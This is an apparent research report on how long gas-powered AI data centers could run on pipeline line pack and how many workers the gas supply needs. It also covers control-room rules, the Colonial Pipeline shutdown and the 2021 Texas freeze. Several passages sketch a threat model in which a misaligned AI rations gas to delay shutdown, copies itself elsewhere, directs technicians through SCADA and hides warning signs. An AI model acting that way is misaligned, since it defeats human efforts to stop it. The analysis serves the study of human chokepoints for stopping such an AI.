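The usable pressure drop is the difference between the normal average pressure in the pipe and the lowest average pressure at which the generators still get enough gas. Dividing it by standard pressure, which is about atmospheric pressure, converts the gas to the cubic feet in which companies sell it. Temperatures are measured from absolute zero, and a cold pipe holds more gas because cold gas is denser. Z, the compressibility factor, corrects for the slight attraction between gas molecules, which makes them pack more tightly than a simple gas law predicts.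 It is around 0.9 for natural gas at these pressures.

How long the gas lasts then depends on how fast the pipe is losing it:

running time = usable line pack ÷ (outflow − inflow)

The lateral to Project Jupiter is a convenient example because its size is public. It doesn't exist yet, and KANW (2026), a public radio station in New Mexico, reported in August that the company had moved the expected start of service to February 2027. The Federal Register notice that gives its dimensions doesn't include an operating pressure, so the 30 bar of usable pressure drop used here is an assumption, though a plausible one for turbines, which often need gas at several hundred psi. For comparison, in 2008 PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety agency, allowed the same company to run a different lateral at up to 1,336 psi (92 bar).

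The calculation takes four steps:

- A pipe 24 inches wide has a cross-section of 3.14 square feet. Over 17.77 miles, or 93,800 feet, that makes about 295,000 cubic feet. (The real figure is slightly lower, because 24 inches includes the steel.)
- A drop of 30 bar is 29.6 times standard pressure. The ground keeps the gas near the standard temperature of 60 degrees Fahrenheit, so the temperature correction is about 1.
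- 295,000 × 29.6 ÷ 0.9 gives a usable line pack of about 9.7 million cubic feet.
- A site that uses 400 MMcf/d burns 0.278 million cubic feet a minute, so with no gas coming in, the line pack lasts about 35 minutes.

How long the gas lasts is proportional to the assumed pressure drop. With a drop of 15 bar, it would last about 17 minutes. Fuel cells need far less pressure than turbines, and if they allow the average pressure to fall by 45 bar, the gas would last about 52 minutes. Project Jupiter now plans to use fuel cells, so the longer time may be more accurate there. These times assume an intact pipe, because a broken pipe loses its line pack to the air.

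How long the pipe lasts depends on demand as much as on pressure. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Energy Transfer’s 17.7-Mile Gas Pipeline for AI Data Center in New Mexico* reports that the lateral would have a single customer, so any gas the site saved would remain available to it. The table shows how long the site could run at different rates of gas use and inflow, assuming a 30-bar pressure drop in every case.

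| Gas burned, MMcf/d | Gas still entering, MMcf/d | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 35 minutes |
| 240 | 0 | about 1 hour |
| 40 | 0 | about 6 hours |
| 400 | 200 | 70 minutes |
| 240 | 200 | about 6 hours |
| 200 | 200 | no limit |

Project Jupiter would burn roughly 240 MMcf/d on average under the output cap that Oracle proposed in October. If a failure halved the lateral's full flow, the site could keep burning gas at that rate for most of a working day before it had to cut back. Cutting its gas use by one sixth would then let it run indefinitely. A partial failure is therefore much less of a threat to a site that can reduce its demand, and AI training is one of the few large industrial loads that an operator can reduce within minutes.

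### What a connected main line adds

The 35 minutes apply only if the lateral is cut off from everything else. If the failure is further away, gas in the main pipeline can also keep flowing toward the site. A wider pipe holds much more gas because its volume rises with the square of its diameter. With the same 30 bar pressure drop, 100 miles of 36-inch main line holds about 123 million cubic feet of usable gas, nearly 13 times as much as the lateral.

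If the site could use all of that gas, the two pipes would supply its 400 MMcf/d for about eight hours. But other customers also draw on the main line. If total demand were 1,000 MMcf/d and nothing came in, the gas would last just over three hours. A main line seldom loses its whole supply at once, though. If it lost a fifth of its inflow, or 200 MMcf/d, the same gas would cover the gap for about 16 hours. By then the pipeline company might have found gas elsewhere, opened a connection to another pipeline or drawn on storage.

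These estimates are generous, because friction prevents a company from lowering the pressure evenly along the whole pipe, and customers at the far end would run short first. The reserve also varies through the day. Pipeline companies let the pressure build overnight and use some of the extra gas when people wake up and turn on their heating, so the pipe holds less at the end of a cold morning than at midnight. A data center is easier to supply in this respect than an ordinary power station, which may need a lot of gas at short notice when demand on the grid jumps. In about 2010, INGAA described such swings as a growing difficulty for pipelines.

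The site also has no automatic claim to the shared gas. Customers with firm service have reserved space in the pipeline, while those with interruptible service pay less and get whatever space remains. In a shortage, the pipeline company would normally cut interruptible deliveries first. A data center with firm service might then have gas for many hours, while one with interruptible service on the same pipeline might have to stop within one or two, even though the pipe still held plenty of gas.

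### Hours for gas, seconds for electricity

The public grid has nothing comparable to line pack. Wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce electricity the moment customers use it. The only reserve that is always available is the energy in the generators' heavy spinning rotors, which turn in step with the grid's frequency (60 cycles per second in the United States). When a power station fails, the remaining generators supply the missing energy by slowing down slightly, which lowers the frequency.

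The formula for running time works here too, with typical values for a large grid. The spinning rotors hold about as much energy as the generators produce in four seconds at full output. But American grids begin to disconnect customers automatically when the frequency falls to around 59.5, and a fall from 60 to 59.5 releases only 1.7% of the energy in the rotors. The usable store is therefore equal to about 0.07 seconds of full output. If the grid lost 5% of its generation and nothing else reacted, it would reach that limit in:

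0.07 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 1.4 seconds

In practice, other generators and batteries respond automatically within those first seconds, and operators bring in further reserves over the next several minutes, so the grid routinely survives the loss of a large power station. The first response has to be automatic because no person could decide anything in that time. A pipeline controller who sees the pressure fall, however, has time to telephone other companies and work out a plan.

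A data center that generates its own power must still balance electricity within seconds, but it has some time if its gas supply stops. A data center that depends on the grid loses its outside supply the instant it is disconnected and has to switch to batteries, then usually to diesel generators. One that depends on a pipeline may have half an hour or much longer after gas stops entering the pipe, and pressure readings show roughly how much time is left.

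That delay is useful after an accidental failure, because it gives people a chance to repair the fault or shut the chips down in an orderly way, but it is a drawback if they are trying to stop a misaligned AI. An AI with control of the site's software could switch off most of the chips and make 35 minutes of gas last for six hours. Even at full power, it might have enough time to copy itself to another data center, since sending a three-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four minutes. Stopping the gas far upstream would also affect homes and power stations on the same pipeline long before it affected the AI. To stop the AI quickly, people would have to act at the site, at the generators or the inlet valve, where only seconds of gas are left in the pipe.

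## The workforce behind gas supply compared with the grid's

Gas reaches a data center's turbines only while people at several companies do their jobs, mostly far from the site. Some of these jobs could go undone for only a few hours before the turbines ran short of fuel, and others for a year. The upkeep argument depends on how long each job can go undone and how much of the work software can already do.

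### One day of gas supply

By early afternoon on the day before delivery, the company that buys gas for the site sends the pipeline company an order, called a nomination, that states how much gas it wants to move and where the gas will enter and leave the pipeline. A 1 GW site with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh would order 216,000 dekatherms for the day. Schedulers, who rely heavily on software, check that the supplier upstream has promised the same amount and that the pipeline has room for it. The gas day begins at 9 a.m. Central time across the United States, and customers can revise their orders several times before and during it. A data center uses gas at a steady rate, so its order may hardly change from one day to the next.

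During the day, controllers keep the flow in balance. They work in a gas control room, often hundreds of miles from the pipes, and use a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from sensors along the route and sends commands to valves and compressors. If more gas leaves than enters, the pressure falls, and a controller can start another compressor, draw on storage or ask a customer to use less. They usually have time to think because pressure changes fairly slowly, according to *Natural Gas System Resilience*, a 2017 fact sheet from the American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities.

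Technicians drive between the stations to change filters and oil, calibrate meters, test emergency equipment and repair compressors. Most compressors run on gas engines or turbines, so they need much the same service as the data center's generators.

Other crews maintain the pipe. Buried steel rusts, and pipeline companies slow this by coating the pipe and running a small electric current through the soil to it. Federal rules require them to check the source of that current six times a year. They must also survey a main pipeline for leaks at least once a year, and more often in populated areas if the gas has no added smell. Every few years, they send a device with sensors through the pipe to look for thin or cracked metal. When a crew has to cut out a bad section, it closes the valves on either side and vents the gas between them. These valves are 5–20 miles apart, according to INGAA's *Operations*.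 Whenever someone else plans to dig nearby, a worker has to mark where the pipe runs, because excavators often damage pipes.

Drilling crews replace the output that old wells lose. Suppose the wells supplying a 1 GW site would lose a quarter of their output, or about 50 MMcf/d, in a year without new drilling. Because new wells also decline, replacing that output might take five to ten new wells a year. One rig that finishes a well every two or three weeks could drill that many in about half a year or less, though a second crew has to fracture the rock and a third has to connect each well to a gathering line.

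### How soon each kind of work matters

The table gives rough times for a pipeline in good condition during a mild season. In a cold week, when the network has little to spare, the shorter times could shrink a lot.

| Work | When its absence would begin to matter | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing flow and pressure | Hours to days | Nearly all of it in normal conditions |
| Scheduling customers' orders | About a day | Nearly all of it |
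| Restarting and repairing compressors | Days to weeks | Restart a unit after a minor fault |
| Changing filters and oil, servicing engines | Weeks to months | Predict when a unit needs service |
| Marking buried pipe before others dig | Weeks to months | Process the requests |
| Drilling and connecting new wells | Months to years | Steer the drill and run some rig machinery |
| Finding and repairing leaks | Months to years | Detect some leaks from sensors or aerial images |
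| Controlling corrosion | Years | Read and adjust the protective current |

The most urgent work is also the easiest to automate, because it consists of reading numbers and sending commands. Most work that requires people on site can go undone for longer before it causes problems, but compressor repair is an important exception.

Scheduling is a special case because gas can keep flowing without an order, as its flow depends only on pressure. But an order gives the pipeline company a reason to deliver, and if the company received none, its staff might close the site's valve. A site without schedulers would lose its commercial permission to take gas before the gas stopped.

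### What already runs without people on site

At the unstaffed compressor stations that EIA described in 2007, a computer runs only as many compressors as the day's flow requires. If it detects a leak or a sudden loss of pressure, an emergency system shuts down the engines, isolates the station's pipes and vents the gas in them, without needing a person's approval.

The labor statistics fit this description. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pipeline Transportation* counts 1,580 operators of gas compressor and pumping stations in the US pipeline industry in 2025. The country has more than 1,400 compressor stations, and keeping one person at each around the clock would take about 7,000 employees. Other workers, such as some of the industry's 4,230 machinery mechanics, probably staff stations too, but most stations must be empty most of the time.

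Valves are less automated. INGAA explains that companies must now install automatic or remotely controlled valves on new pipelines and on sections that they replace entirely. Many older pipelines, including many from the 1950s and 1960s, still have valves that must be closed by hand, so a worker may have to drive to the valve to stop the gas.

Automatic shutdown is designed to protect people and equipment, so it tends to stop the gas when something goes wrong. Someone then has to find out why and decide whether a restart is safe. Automatic shutdown therefore makes a pipeline with few staff safer, but it also makes an unattended pipeline likely to stop delivering gas.

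Pipeline companies also use AI in narrower ways. Software that simulates gas flow and proposes compressor settings is older than today's AI models. Machine learning now helps companies forecast demand, predict compressor faults and find small leaks from pressure readings or aerial images. In most of these uses, the software appears to advise a controller, who makes the decision. Normal balancing would be fairly easy for a capable AI system, because the physics is well understood and the pressure changes slowly. It is harder when the sensors are wrong and a controller has to ask someone at the station what they can see.

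### The control room rule

The federal rule on gas control rooms, 49 CFR 192.631, is written for control rooms with a person in charge. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) introduced it to reduce human error. Pipeline companies must define each controller's responsibilities, give controllers the information and training they need, prevent fatigue, and manage alarms so that controllers don't overlook the serious ones. They must also involve the control room when they change equipment and, after a reportable accident, examine whether a controller's actions contributed to it.

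Federal rules define a controller as a qualified individual who remotely monitors and controls a pipeline and has authority and accountability for doing so. The rule covers the remote control of compressors as well as pipes and valves, according to PHMSA's *Control Room Management FAQs* (2018). Someone who watches the screens and telephones a technician to close a valve, without ever sending a command, is also a controller, according to a PHMSA inspection guide. *Control Room Management* (Herrin, 2016), a set of slides from the Texas pipeline regulator, also counts both remote actions and phone calls as controller functions.

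Software can't turn a stuck valve, but it can tell a technician by telephone to do it, and the technician may not know whether a person or a program gave the instruction. An AI that controlled the SCADA system might therefore keep some of the physical work going for as long as field staff trusted the control room.

If a gas company's control room handles only main pipelines without a compressor station, the company needs to follow little more than the parts of the rule on fatigue. The 18-mile lateral planned for Project Jupiter seems to have no compressor, so it might qualify if it had its own control room. But PHMSA notes that the exception applies only if every pipeline the room operates qualifies. If the same controllers also run a main line with compressors, the whole rule applies to the lateral too.

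The rule does little to prevent a company from automating individual decisions, because the accountable person it requires could spend the shift approving whatever the software proposed. But it also requires companies to test each year how their staff would communicate if they had to operate the pipeline manually. That practice would matter if people no longer trusted the software, as happened at an oil-products pipeline in 2021.

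### Why managers stopped the Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel through about 5,500 miles of pipe between Texas and New Jersey. In 2021, it supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May, shortly before 5 a.m., an employee in the control room found a ransom note on a computer. Criminals had broken into the company's business network and locked some of its files.

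The pipes and pumps were intact, and the company had no evidence that the intruders had reached the system that controlled them, but managers ordered a shutdown because they couldn't rule it out. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee the following month that staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55 a.m. and finished by 6:10. By the time Colonial began to restart it on 12 May, thousands of filling stations in the Southeast had run out of fuel, partly because drivers had rushed to fill their tanks.

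Colonial shut down its whole pipeline in 15 minutes, without anyone damaging equipment or visiting a valve. A small group of people had the authority to do this and acted on suspicion alone, which supports the view that a control room is a strong human chokepoint. But they had a ransom note to alert them, and an AI trying to keep its fuel supply would try to avoid giving such a warning. Colonial's managers were also protecting their own pipeline, whereas a gas company's managers might hesitate if asked to cut off a paying customer over something the customer's computers might do.

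The episode also shows that when computers fail, a pipeline depends on workers who can run it manually. While its main lines were down, Colonial ran part of its network under manual control, but only for a limited time. In 2022, federal regulators proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, arguing that poor preparation for manual shutdown and restart had made the shortage worse. A company that automates its control room may have fewer people who know how to operate the pipeline manually.

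A liquid pipeline has almost no equivalent to a gas pipeline's line pack. Its customers rely on storage tanks instead, which is why most drivers noticed the Colonial shutdown only after several days.

### How many people work in each system

No official statistic covers exactly the people who supply gas. US pipelines employed 57,600 people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Pipeline Transportation* (2026), but this includes oil pipelines. The Bureau's *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing* (2026) covers natural gas pipelines alone and gives 79.9 million hours of work in 2025. At 40 hours a week, or 2,080 a year, that is about 38,400 full-time jobs. This estimate is probably close, since FRED Trends' *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing*, a copy of a related government series, gives 36,300 jobs for 2024.

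Local gas utilities employ about three times as many people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Utilities* (2026) gives 237.8 million hours for gas distribution in 2025, or about 114,000 full-time jobs. Vertical IQ's *Natural Gas Distribution*, a commercial industry profile, lists 116,100 workers. Most of these workers serve homes and small businesses through low-pressure pipes, which a data center with a lateral from a main pipeline doesn't use.

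Most of the workforce is at the wells, where gas workers can't be cleanly separated from oil workers because many wells produce both. Oil and gas extraction employed 116,100 people in March 2026, according to Rigzone's *USA Oil, Gas Workforce Hits Lowest Level Since 2022*. That figure leaves out the contractors who do much of the drilling and well service. In Texas, support activities employed twice as many people as extraction in January, according to industry figures in Exarheas's *USA Oil, Gas Workforce Shrinks in 7 of Last 10 Years*. If the same ratio held nationally, extraction and support together would employ about 350,000 people.

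The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) gives a broader figure of 405,000 for 2025, which includes support workers but also coal and nuclear fuel. The two numbers are compatible, since coal mining and its contractors would account for much of the difference.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Utilities* (2026) counts 420,600 jobs in electricity generation, transmission and distribution in 2025. The Department of Energy reports higher figures, with 192,000 workers in utility generation and 457,000 in electricity and gas delivery combined. Adding these and subtracting the 114,000 in gas distribution gives about 535,000 for electricity. The gap may exist because the Bureau's count doesn't fully cover utilities owned by cities and other public bodies.

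Automation hasn't steadily reduced these numbers. Hours worked on gas pipelines rose by 17% between 2021 and 2025. The electricity workforce grew by more than 10% over the same period, after shrinking by 30% between 1987 and 2021. Extraction changed the most, with employment falling by about a third between April 2016 and March 2026 while US gas production rose a great deal. Drillers therefore needed fewer people per unit of gas, but pipeline companies automated their stations long ago and may have had less labor left to save.

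### Workers per terawatt-hour

Dividing each workforce by the energy it delivers makes the two systems easier to compare. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, which a 1 GW site uses in about six weeks. The energy totals below are round numbers for recent US output and sales, so the results are approximate.

- US wells produce about 39 trillion cubic feet of gas a year. At 1,037 Btu per cubic foot and 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour, that is about 12,000 TWh. Some of it goes abroad, but the same wells and pipelines handle it.
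- Electricity customers in the United States use about 4,100 TWh a year.
- Gas pipelines have 38,400 ÷ 12,000 = 3.2 workers per TWh of gas. Distribution has 114,000 ÷ 12,000 = 9.5.
- If half of the 405,000 extraction workers produce gas, extraction has 202,500 ÷ 12,000 = 17 workers per TWh of gas.
- The grid has 420,600 ÷ 4,100 = 103 workers per TWh of electricity.

These figures aren't comparable yet, because a turbine turns less than half of its fuel into electricity. At a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh, it needs 9,000 ÷ 3,412 = 2.64 TWh of gas to generate 1 TWh, so the gas figures must be multiplied by 2.64. The on-site plant's own staff add about six workers per TWh, if 50 people work at a 1 GW plant that generates 8.8 TWh a year.

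| Part of the system | Workers | Per TWh of gas | Per TWh of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas extraction, including support | 202,500 | 17 | 45 |
| Gas pipelines | 38,400 | 3.2 | 8 |
| On-site plant | 50 per GW | – | 6 |
| **On-site supply in total** | – | – | **59** |
| Gas distribution, not used by the site | 114,000 | 9.5 | 25 |
| Electric utilities, without their fuel supply | 420,600 | – | 103 |

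The grid's figure leaves out the people who supply fuel to its power stations. Gas generates about 40% of the grid's electricity, and a typical gas power station there uses about 2.3 TWh of gas for each TWh it generates. At 20 extraction and pipeline workers per TWh of gas, this adds 0.4 × 2.3 × 20 ≈ 18 workers per TWh of electricity, for a total of about 120. Coal miners would add a few more. On this measure, the grid needs about twice as many people per unit of electricity as an on-site gas plant.

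The weakest assumption is that half of the extraction workers produce gas. Gas makes up somewhat more than half of the energy in the country's combined oil and gas output, but most rigs drill for oil. If only a quarter of the workers produced gas, on-site supply would need about 37 workers per TWh. If all 405,000 did, which is impossible, on-site supply would need about 103, but the grid's total would also rise, to about 137, and would still be larger.

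### Why the grid's lead may not apply to a data center

A large part of the grid's workforce maintains local wires, reads meters and serves millions of small customers. A 1 GW data center connects to high-voltage lines and uses few of those services, and it doesn't need a local gas utility either. A fairer comparison would leave out local distribution on both sides.

The Department of Energy counts 192,000 electricity generation workers, or 47 per TWh of electricity sold. Adding 18 for the gas supply gives 65, plus a smaller number for high-voltage line crews, whom the statistics don't count separately. The department says its count excludes plants that utilities neither own nor operate, so the true figure is probably higher. Even so, the grid estimate is close to the 59 estimated for on-site gas, and both could easily be off by a third. The statistics don't show that either system needs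 clearly more people for a customer this large.

Utilities and pipeline companies also hire contractors to build and replace their lines, and the Department of Energy counts 555,000 construction workers in energy transmission, distribution and storage. With contractors and suppliers included, electricity delivery employs roughly 900,000 people and gas delivery about 260,000. (The Department of Energy's *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* (2026) gives only the number of new jobs and the rounded growth rates, from which these totals are calculated.) That is about 220 workers per TWh of electricity and 22 per TWh of gas, or 57 per TWh of electricity generated from gas after the turbine's losses. But many of these people are building new capacity, and existing customers could do without them for years.

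Two large pipeline companies move a great deal of gas with few employees. Williams had about 5,800 employees according to its annual report for 2024, and says it handles about a third of the country's natural gas. A third of 12,000 TWh is 4,000 TWh, so Williams has about 1.5 workers per TWh. Kinder Morgan reported about 10,900 employees for the same year and says it moves about 40% of the country's gas, which gives 2.3 workers per TWh, although some of its staff work on oil pipelines and terminals. Both figures are below the national average of 3.2, partly because gas often passes through several companies' pipes on its way to a customer, and each company counts the same gas.

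At the average rates, a 1 GW site running all year accounts for the work of about 460 people off site, around 390 of them in extraction. This work is spread across small shares of the time of many more people, at companies that also serve homes, factories and power stations, so there is no separate team that anyone could identify or call out on strike. These workers couldn't withhold their labor from the AI without also withholding it from everyone else on the same pipeline, unless they closed the site's own valve.

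The site would need workers with particular skills at particular places, such as a controller for the right pipeline and a mechanic who knows the right make of compressor, so 460 gas workers chosen at random could not keep it supplied. Energy companies already have particular difficulty finding repair workers and people with electrical skills, and they compete with data centers for them, according to MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew*, a summary of the Department of Energy's report.

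### Which system could run longer with few people

The number of workers per TWh measures how much labor a system uses in normal times, but not how long it could last without that labor. That depends on how quickly faults build up and whether the system can tolerate them.

Most gas pipe is underground, where wind and falling trees can't reach it, and the wells, storage fields and line pack described earlier let supply decline gradually. The grid has no such buffer, and a storm can bring down lines that thousands of workers then have to repair. High-voltage lines are sturdier than local ones, so a data center might keep its connection after nearby homes lose theirs. But the grid's power stations also need operators and fuel, so a long failure of the gas supply would affect the grid too.

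Compressors are likely to limit how long an unattended pipeline can keep up its full flow. Take a 500-mile route with seven stations, each with four compressors, of which it needs three. Suppose that each compressor runs for an average of 1,000 hours before it stops with a fault that software can't clear, the same assumption as for the turbines earlier. The chance that all seven stations still have at least three working compressors after t hours is:

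(4x³ − 3x⁴)⁷, where x = e^(−t/1,000)

This falls to 50% after about 150 hours, or six days, when the flow would probably start to drop. The chance that at least one station had lost all four of its compressors would reach 50% after nearly five weeks. Even then, the pipe could carry about 71% of its normal flow past that station, on the figures used earlier. If each compressor lasted 3,000 hours on average, the two times would be about two and a half weeks and 14 weeks.

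As with the turbines, a shared fault could make the real result much worse. A software failure or a run of emergency shutdowns could stop several stations on the first day. Without controllers to limit deliveries to other customers, a data center at the far end of the pipeline might be among the first to run short of gas.

A small crew could extend these times considerably. Controllers could direct the remaining gas to the customers that mattered most, and a few mechanics could travel to whichever station had failed. A small crew would probably help a gas network more than the grid, because a pipeline has few machines, all in known places, while damage to the grid can appear anywhere along thousands of miles of wire. Gas supply could probably run longer than the grid with few people, although nobody appears to have tested this for either one.

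But an on-site plant needs working generators as well as gas. Under the same 1,000-hour assumption, the group of turbines described earlier falls below full power after about two and a half weeks, soon after the pipeline's flow might begin to drop. The site would face both problems within about a month, and solving only one would gain it little time. The slow decline of the wells would become the main limit only if people or capable robots had kept repairing the compressors and turbines until then.

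## How gas supply fails, and how concentrated it is compared with the grid

Parts of the gas network have lost electricity, equipment or access for repair crews many times, although no one has tested how the network would run without its workforce. These past failures show which parts stop first and how far the disruption spreads. They matter most to an islanded site, which needs gas to keep arriving even when the public grid is disrupted.

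### Whether gas still flows in a blackout

In 2013, MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied for the Defense Department whether a blackout would also cut off natural gas, because military bases were considering gas generators for backup power. In *Interdependence of the Electricity Generation System and the Natural Gas System*, Judson (2013) pessimistically assumed that a widespread power failure would stop every gas well and processing plant, although many of them make their own power. Customers would then have only the gas in underground storage.

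Judson calculated how many days the gas in storage at the end of each month from 2001 to 2012 would have lasted, given the consumption that actually followed. It would have lasted 17 to 105 days if power stations on the grid burned no gas, and 13 to 67 days if they did. Much of the variation was seasonal. With the power stations off, the gas would have lasted an average of 39 days in a blackout that began in March, after the winter had drained the storage fields, and 90 days in one that began in August.

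A Defense Department summary by SERDP-ESTCP, two of the department's research programs, reports "minimal risk" to gas deliveries in outages of two weeks to three months. This is more reassuring than the study it summarizes. Stored gas would last between two weeks and three months depending on the season, so gas deliveries would probably continue through a two-month blackout that began in August, but probably not one that began in March. Judson also expected minimal impact only from outages confined to several states, where gas could come in from outside.

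Judson's other assumptions bias the estimate in both directions. It is too low in that it leaves out the fall in demand during a blackout, when many power stations and household boilers would stop. The pipeline companies put that fall at about 20%. Judson also assumes that every region has its fair share of stored gas, although some have very little, and that storage fields can release gas as fast as customers want it. Both of these assumptions make the estimate too high.

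It also assumes the pipelines keep working. On the four pipelines for which Judson gives figures, between half and all of the compressors burned gas and so didn't need the grid. On the pipeline where only half did, the company estimated that losing every electric compressor would cut the flow to 70–75% of normal. The friction formula gives almost the same answer, about 71%, if every second station stops. But this holds only if the electric stations are spread evenly along the route. Losing several in a row could leave one section with almost no pressure.

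Judson was much less confident about a blackout that covered a whole section of the national grid and outlasted the stored gas. Even customers with firm service would lose their guarantee, because their contracts excuse the pipeline company when something outside its control, such as a war, flood or strike, prevents delivery. Judson thought gas generators with no second fuel would then be unlikely to keep running. No American blackout had been that long and that wide, so nobody could check the estimate against a real case.

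The study can't show how long gas would flow without workers, because its scenario removes only the electricity. When a compressor station loses contact with the control room, it keeps running at its last setting and the company sends a crew to operate it by hand. Workers also refuel the backup generators and decide which storage fields to draw on. If the workers disappeared instead, the wells wouldn't all stop on the first day, but compressors would start to fail, perhaps within a week under the earlier assumptions. A lot of gas might then be stuck in storage.

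Data centers with their own turbines would also shorten Judson's estimate, because they would keep burning gas during a blackout. If developers build 35 GW of on-site plants, the plants would use about 7 Bcf/d at full output. All US customers other than power stations use roughly 55 Bcf/d on average, so the added demand would make the stored gas run out about a ninth sooner.

### What one electric compressor station can do

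Judson learned about electric compressors by asking three pipeline companies. A decade later, a Carnegie Mellon University team led by Sean Smillie tried to count them nationwide. Using data from 2008 to 2020 on nearly 1,500 compressor stations, the team found that about 10% were electric. *The Electricity Journal* published the study in 2023, and the university describes it in *U.S. natural gas pipelines vulnerable to electric outages*.

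A power cut can stop every electric compressor at a station. Stations usually have enough backup power for their control systems, lights and cooling fans, but the compressors need far more. The stations on the new pipeline across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona will average 44,000 horsepower, or about 33 MW. If a station of that size used electric motors, it would need a small power plant to keep them running during a power cut.

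The team built hydraulic models, which calculate the pressure and flow of gas through a pipeline, to find out how a power cut would affect customers. The models apply a more exact version of the friction formula to each stretch of pipe and add the pressure that each working compressor station restores. When the researchers remove the electric compressors at one station, the pressure downstream falls, and some power plants can no longer draw the gas they need. Using models checked against past events, the team found that a power cut at a single compressor station could shut down more than 2 GW of gas-fired generation, about twice the output of a large nuclear reactor.

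A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. Two gigawatts of fairly efficient power plants, with a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh, burn about 324 MMcf/d. The pipeline in the earlier example lost 29% of its flow when one of its stations failed. With the same percentage loss, a pipeline that normally carried about 1.1 Bcf/d would lose enough gas to stop 2 GW of generation, and many long-distance pipelines are at least that large. The actual effect depends on how much gas is in the pipe when the power fails and on which customers the company cuts off first.

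M. Granger Morgan, one of the study's coauthors, said that some of these losses could equal or exceed the worst single failure that grid planners now prepare for. The losses could also grow, because a blackout that stops a compressor station cuts off gas to power stations downstream, which leaves the grid with even less electricity. Su, Blumsack and Webster (2024), in *Reliability Model of Joint Electricity and Natural Gas System*, simulated failures on a test network and found that a larger share of electric compressors made the consequences worse, to a degree that depended on where the compressors and the gas power stations were.

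Judson's optimism and Carnegie Mellon's warning are compatible. A national network can lose a tenth of its compressor stations and still deliver most of its gas, while customers just beyond one of those stations go short. An islanded data center there still depends on the grid, because the grid powers the station. Its owner might not know this without asking the pipeline company about every station on the route. The electric utility might not know either, so the Carnegie Mellon team urged utilities to add these stations to the lists of customers whose power they protect in an emergency.

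### The freeze of February 2021

The best-documented failure of American gas supply came in February 2021, when extreme cold settled over Texas and neighboring states for more than a week. FERC investigated it with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that gas output in the 48 contiguous states fell 28%, from 90.8 Bcf/d on 8 February to 65.4 Bcf/d on 17 February. The lost gas could have fueled about 120 GW of turbines that burn 9,000 Btu per kWh. In Texas, gas output fell to 70% below its January average.

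Most of the loss began at the wells. Raw gas comes up with water, which can freeze in the wellhead and the small pipes around it and block the flow. FERC and NERC attribute 58% of the lost production to the weather, including wells that companies closed in advance to protect them and wells that crews couldn't reach on icy roads. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021), a press release, attributes 43.3% to a narrower category of freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5% to power cuts at wells and other gas facilities. The full report gives 21.5% in one place and 23.5% in another, so power cuts probably caused between a fifth and a quarter of the loss.

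Gas output began to fall around 7 February, about a week before ERCOT ordered its first blackouts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. By then, fuel problems had already reduced output at 60% of the gas-fired generators that had such problems during the storm. The blackouts then made the gas shortage worse, because utilities cut power to gas facilities that nobody had told them to protect. None of the grid-powered producers that investigators sampled had registered a site as critical. Only 8% of the processing plants had done so, and only 16 of the 50 plants that answered had another source of power.

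The main pipelines did much better. Most of their compressors burned gas, and companies had built up line pack before the storm and drew heavily on storage during it. Pipeline companies reported 128 incidents at compressor stations, of which about 16% reduced the flow. Power cuts caused only four incidents. Most companies kept staff at their compressor stations around the clock, and faults that affected operations took an average of 25 hours to fix. Because companies had more people than usual at the stations, the pipelines' good performance is weak evidence of how they would run without people.

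The storm also showed that many wells depend on trucks to haul away the water that comes up with the gas. The water collects in tanks, and when icy roads kept the trucks out, the tanks filled and the wells shut down automatically, as had also happened in a 2011 freeze. One producer had connected some of its wells to water pipes in 2020, which helped keep them running. If nobody came to work, full tanks would probably stop many wells within days or weeks, long before their natural decline made much difference. The months or years allowed earlier for drilling new wells apply only while somebody keeps emptying the tanks at the old ones.

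ERCOT's operators had far less time than the gas companies. Early on 15 February, generators were failing so quickly that the grid's frequency fell below a safe limit. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected to protect itself, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The operators ordered utilities to cut off more and more customers, and the frequency recovered after more than four minutes below the limit. By 7 p.m. that day, they had ordered 20,000 MW of cuts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died.

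Neighboring grid operators imported nearly 13,000 MW from states farther east, where the weather was milder. ERCOT's connections to other grids limited its imports to 1,220 MW.

Pipeline companies threatened to penalize customers who took more gas than their suppliers had put into the pipe. The operators of seven pipelines declared that they couldn't meet some of their obligations, which affected 14 customers with firm service, including four gas-fired generators. But about half of the power stations with firm service on a sample of pipelines received at least as much gas over the month as they had ordered. Only 29% of the gas-fired generators that failed for lack of fuel had firm contracts for both the gas and the space in the pipeline. A contract for space alone wouldn't have helped a customer whose supplier's wells had frozen.

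A data center with good contracts could still have lost power, because generators froze too. Freezing caused 44% of the generator failures in the storm, compared with 31% for fuel problems of all kinds. In 81% of the freezing failures, the temperature was above the minimum the owner said the generator was designed for. Spare turbines of the same design might have frozen at the same time.

According to computer modeling summarized in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Natural Gas and Electricity Interdependency* (2024), four states could have lost another 2.8 GW of power in the storm. The modeling team has since begun to study what would happen to the grid if a single large gas facility, such as a storage field or a compressor station, failed.

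### The Christmas storm of December 2022

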